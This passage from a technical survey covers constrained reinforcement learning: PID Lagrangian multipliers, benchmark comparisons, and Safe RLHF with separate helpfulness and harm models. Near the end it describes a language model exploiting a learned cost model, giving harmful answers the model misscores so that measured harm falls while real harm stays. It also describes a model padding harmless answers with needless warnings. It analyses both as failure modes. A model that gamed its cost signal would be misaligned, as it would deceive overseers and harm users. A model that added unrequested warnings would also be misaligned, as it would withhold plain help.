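Control engineers would recognise this behaviour. A controller that responds to the accumulated error is called an integral controller. It removes lasting errors, but it responds late and overshoots, like a heating system that keeps running because the room was cold an hour ago. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the ordinary multiplier update is an integral controller, and add the two terms that engineers usually combine with it:

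λ = max(K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂, 0).

Here Δ is the current excess V_c(π) − b, and I is the running sum of past excesses, which the method keeps at or above zero. The last term, ∂, is the rise in cost since the previous update, or zero if the cost fell. The user chooses the three weights, called gains. When K_P = K_D = 0, this is the ordinary update.

Suppose K_I = 0.01 and K_P = 0.1, and the cost jumps from its limit of 25 to 45. The integral term raises λ by 0.2 per update while the cost stays at 45. The proportional term, K_P Δ, raises λ by 2 at once and disappears as soon as the cost is back at 25. The derivative term, K_D ∂, can act earlier because it responds to a rising cost even below the limit.

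The convex examples show why this helps. For small steps, x moves like a weight on a spring, with the curvature f″ + λg″ acting as friction. In the one-variable example with solution x = 1, the friction at the solution is 2, so the primal-dual run settled down. With f(x) = −x and g(x) = x − 1, there is no curvature, so x circled the solution without friction to slow it. A proportional term adds friction equal to K_P times the squared slope of g. With the earlier step size of 0.1, the swings in x grew by 37% per turn, but with K_P = 0.5 they shrink by about 72% per turn.

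Stooke and colleagues tested the idea on Safety Gym with PPO. On a task where Doggo presses buttons, the ordinary multiplier update made the cost swing above and below the limit throughout training. Adding a proportional term with gain K_P = 1 removed the swings at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200, and the return stayed good.

A larger K_I also suppresses the swings, but it can lower the return. When they varied K_I over several powers of ten on another Doggo task, high values controlled the cost but made λ jump between extremes, so the robot could work on its task only part of the time. With a proportional term, the return stayed high for K_I below about 0.1. On all four tasks tested this way, the proportional term also reduced the total excess cost over training across that range. They report these results as curves, averaged over four runs per setting.

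Two of their other changes have become common. They divide the whole objective by 1 + λ, so that a large multiplier doesn't produce a huge step. With λ = 9, the reward has a weight of 0.1 and the cost 0.9. They also rescale the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient. Otherwise, multiplying all rewards by 10 would multiply the correct λ by 10, and the gains would need retuning. With the rescaling, training curves were nearly identical for rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10.

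Noise in the measured cost limits how useful the extra terms are. If each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 5, the derivative term averages about 2.8K_D even when the true cost is constant, because it includes only increases in the measured cost. The integral term can shrink to offset this, unless it is already at zero. Stooke and colleagues smooth the inputs of both extra terms to reduce the effect of noise.

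*Saute RL* (2022), however, reports no significant difference between PID control and TRPO with an ordinary multiplier, even after a lot of tuning, and neither method converged on one of the tasks. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a more general controller from control engineering, which estimates the total disturbance to the cost and compensates for it. The ordinary and PID updates are both special cases. The paper claims less oscillation than either, but all its tests are in simulation.

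### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. They first trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 to map the best return available at each cost. Then they compared three ways to set the multiplier, at two cost limits per task: a fixed value chosen from the map, the ordinary update and PID control. They ran each setting with ten seeds, which fix the random numbers in a run, such as the network's initial weights.

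By my count from the paper's table, the ordinary update kept the average cost within the limit in 12 of the 16 combinations of task and limit, and PID control and the fixed multiplier each did so in nine.

The ordinary update never exceeded a limit by more than 11%, whereas with PID control the average cost on one task was 27.5, against a limit of 10.

This is limited evidence against PID control because Spoor and colleagues tested only one setting, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and no derivative term. The ordinary update had a step size of 0.035. By the paper's formulas, an excess of 20 raises the ordinary multiplier by 0.7 per update but the PID integral by only 0.002, and the proportional term adds another 0.002. They therefore compared a fast integral controller with a very slow one. Stooke and colleagues' gains of 0.25 and 1 remain untested on these tasks.

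Spoor and colleagues' results for single runs are more worrying because costs vary widely. On the task of driving in a circle with a limit of 25, the ordinary update had an average cost of 19.9 with a standard deviation of 7.7 across seeds. If the costs are roughly normally distributed, about a quarter of runs break the limit. On a running task with the same limit, PID control averaged 16.8 with a standard deviation of 28.3. Spoor and colleagues suggest that users might train with a stricter limit than they need.

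The maps also conflict with the theory in one place. The best return should be a concave function of the limit, but for a hopping robot it rises steeply up to a cost of about 25, slowly up to about 300, and then steeply again. Either training did not find the best policies at the middle costs, or the slower rise there is noise, since results varied a lot between seeds.

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison on a GPU-based simulator. They trained each method for 500 million steps on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, usually with ten seeds, and again set the limit at 25. For each method, the table gives the number of the 24 task-difficulty combinations on which it met the limit, and the number on which it had the highest return among the methods that met the limit.

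| Method | How it handles the limit | Within the limit | Highest safe return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | ordinary multiplier | 23 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | small policy steps with a bound on expected cost | 20 | 6 |
| PPO-PID | PID multiplier | 19 | 1 |
| P3O | penalty that rises after violations | 17 | 8 |
| CRPO | switching | 14 | 3 |
| PPO-Cost | fixed penalty | 12 | 1 |
| PPO-Sauté | remaining cost budget added to the state | 6 | 1 |
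| PPO | ignores it | 3 | 2 |

The ordinary multiplier was again the most reliable way to meet the limit, but it rarely earned the highest reward. CRPO did worse than its own two experiments would suggest, possibly because Tomilin and colleagues evaluated the final policy of each run. CRPO's guarantee covers only the policies that passed its cost test, and a run can easily end just after a reward step that broke the limit.

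Findings differ on how sensitive these methods are to the step size of the multiplier. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) reports that with the wrong step size, PPO-Lagrangian and a related method often become unstable or balance safety and reward poorly. Tomilin and colleagues found that the cost stayed close to the limit across most settings of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and FOCOPS. Their much longer runs may explain the difference, since they give a slow multiplier time to adjust. The *Adaptive Shielding* paper also proposes a competing method, so there was less reason to search for good settings for the other two.

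In Tomilin and colleagues' tests, the return depended far more on ordinary learning parameters than on safety parameters. On a box-pushing task, lowering PPO's limit on policy changes from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the returns of three methods from 25–34 to about 81, moving them ahead of FOCOPS. A ranking of safety methods can therefore depend on how well researchers tuned PPO.

They also measured how many seeds a comparison needs. The half-width of the 95% confidence interval was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On the hardest tasks it was still about 30% with 20 seeds, because some runs never learned anything useful. Ray and colleagues used three seeds and Stooke and colleagues used four runs, so only the large differences in their results are reliable.

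Fixed multipliers do even worse. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a simulated drone from stored data with five fixed multipliers. At the strictest of three limits, the costs were 18.2, 16.5, 2.5, 0 and 0 times the limit. No multiplier brought the cost to just below any of the three limits. The vehicle that jumped from always fast to always slow had the same problem.

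A policy that meets the limit on average can still have very bad episodes. In one car task in *Saute RL*, PID control had an average cost of 13.7 during training, but one episode in ten cost at least 48 and one in a hundred at least 83. The figures for unconstrained training were 19.9, 52 and 68, so the most extreme episodes were worse under PID control. The paper's own method, which adds the remaining cost budget to the robot's state, kept the average at 0.2 and the 99% quantile at zero for slightly less reward. Its poor results in the CRAX table suggest that this success doesn't transfer easily to other tasks.

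### Separate scores for help and harm

Ray and colleagues argued in 2019 that methods for learning rewards from human judgements could also learn costs. They were responding to critics who said that constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. Later work on language models used such methods to learn costs.

Developers often train a language model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In the terms used for robots, the prompt and the text so far are the state, the next word or word fragment is the action, and the whole answer is the trajectory.

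A single score has to combine helpfulness and harmlessness. A clear recipe for a poison is helpful and harmful, while a refusal is harmless and useless, and raters who must pick one answer have to trade these off themselves. Dai and colleagues separate the two in *Safe RLHF* (2023). One set of comparisons trains a reward model R for helpfulness, and another trains a cost model C for harm. The language model then has to

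maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d,

where x is the prompt, y is the answer and d is the limit. The average is over prompts and over the model's random choice of words. PPO updates the language model, and a multiplier λ rises or falls with a moving average of the measured cost.

Both scores arrive only at the end of an answer. At every word there is also a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which keeps the text fluent and stops the model from exploiting quirks of the scores. Call its total K. The method takes half of K from the reward and adds the other half to the cost, and divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, as Stooke and colleagues did. The result is

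(R − K/2 − λ(C + K/2)) / (1 + λ) = (R − λC)/(1 + λ) − K/2,

so the pull towards the original model has the same strength whatever λ is. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) trains with the same 1/(1 + λ) factor.

Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, in three rounds of training. Human raters judged the trained model both more helpful and less harmful than the original. This shows that the two goals needn't conflict for a model with little previous safety training. It is weaker evidence about models that have already had a lot of safety training, because making them even safer may reduce their helpfulness more.

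The multiplier update deserves a closer look. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also process images, prints it as

ln λ_{k+1} = ln λ_k + α λ_k J_C,

where J_C is the measured excess and α the step size. The logarithm keeps λ positive without a cut-off at zero. But the factor λ_k on the right makes a large multiplier move very fast and a small one very slowly. With α = 0.1 and a constant excess of 1, λ needs about 90 updates to rise from 0.1 to 1, while the ordinary update needs nine. From 1, it passes 300 after 12 more updates, when the ordinary update would have reached 2.2. A run that has been safe for a long time would therefore react late to new violations and might then overreact.

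### When safe answers offset harmful ones

The cost in Safety Gym is never negative, so a robot can't cancel the cost of unsafe behavior by being extra careful. A learned cost model can give negative scores, so safe answers can offset harmful ones, as safe episodes did in the earlier example with two starting places. Suppose scores above zero mean harm, a third of answers score +2, and the rest score −1. The average is zero, so the language model satisfies a limit of zero even though a third of its answers are harmful.

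*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation" and found it in practice. At the end of training with Safe RLHF, about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe. The paper's alternative replaces C by max(C, 0) and requires

E[max(C(x, y), 0)] = 0,

which holds only if practically every answer is safe. With this rectified cost, only a few answers per batch were unsafe at the end. These counts come from training batches, so they show that the new constraint does what it should to the measured cost, but they don't show how people would judge the answers.

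Under the average limit, the model gains by making a harmless answer even safer, for example by adding warnings to a soup recipe. Rectification also removes this incentive, because the rectified cost of a safe answer is already zero.

Under the rectified constraint E[max(C, 0)] ≤ 0, a single unsafe answer in a batch raises the multiplier λ permanently, because the rectified cost is never negative and so cannot lower it. Like an almost-sure constraint, this one violates Slater's condition. Under the 1/(1 + λ) scaling, a multiplier of 99 leaves the reward with 1% of the weight, and the model may stop learning to be helpful. A small positive limit, such as E[max(C, 0)] ≤ 0.01, would let λ fall again.

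A method that penalises max(E[C], 0) averages costs before rectifying them, so safe answers still offset harmful ones. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the learned multiplier with a fixed penalty. A fixed penalty avoids oscillation, but it prevents offsetting only if it applies to each answer separately.

A designer could instead limit the average cost for each prompt. A safe answer about soup then couldn't offset a harmful one about poison, though answers to the same prompt could still offset each other. Each prompt would need its own multiplier, and with millions of prompts, only a neural network could produce them all. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a network for limits that apply in each state.

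*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several other successors to Safe RLHF:

- HC-RLHF replaces the limit on the average with a guarantee that holds with high confidence.
- RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. In the usual meaning of dominance, the share of answers above any given cost may not be larger than in a reference distribution, so very safe answers can't make up for very harmful ones.
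- SafeDPO solves the constrained problem by supervised learning and needs no reinforcement learning.

The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates text. An operator could therefore change the trade-off without retraining the model, but anyone with a copy of the model could also run it without LARA.

### Where the theorems stop applying

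The problem is not convex for either robots or language models. A flexible enough network may keep the duality gap small, but training may still not find the best policy for a given λ. The hopping robot's uneven trade-off between return and cost may be an example of this training failure.

The estimates are noisy and biased. Ray and colleagues updated the policies for the Point and Car robots on batches of 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 20, the average of 30 has a standard error of 3.7, which is 15% of the limit. A multiplier can average out this noise, but not the errors of the networks that predict future reward and cost, because those errors persist from one update to the next and push the policy in a wrong direction. The moving average in Safe RLHF also lags behind the current model's cost, since it includes the costs of earlier versions.

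Policy updates are also far from exact. PPO removes the incentive to change an action's probability once it has moved by a set fraction, often 20%, so its steps do not follow the gradient of the Lagrangian. Stooke and colleagues note that the convergence proofs for multiplier methods in deep reinforcement learning require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, and that a slow multiplier allows many unsafe policies before the penalty takes effect. Their controller adjusts the multiplier quickly, so those proofs do not cover it.

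The cost can also measure the wrong thing, as it did for the vehicle with the faulty sensor. Safety Gym assigns the same cost to a step of light contact as to a step of violent collision. Its easier goal task has a vase on the floor, but hitting the vase adds no cost.

The difficulty is greater for language models because the cost is predicted by a learned model. Comparisons between answers determine only differences in cost. If the cost model added 5 to every answer's cost, it would fit the comparisons equally well, but a limit of zero would be stricter. Setting the zero point therefore requires additional labels that mark individual answers as safe or unsafe. Training also pushes the language model toward answers that the cost model scores as harmless, including harmful ones that it scores incorrectly. The measured cost can then fall while the real harm stays the same, and the multiplier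 falls too because its update uses only the measured cost.
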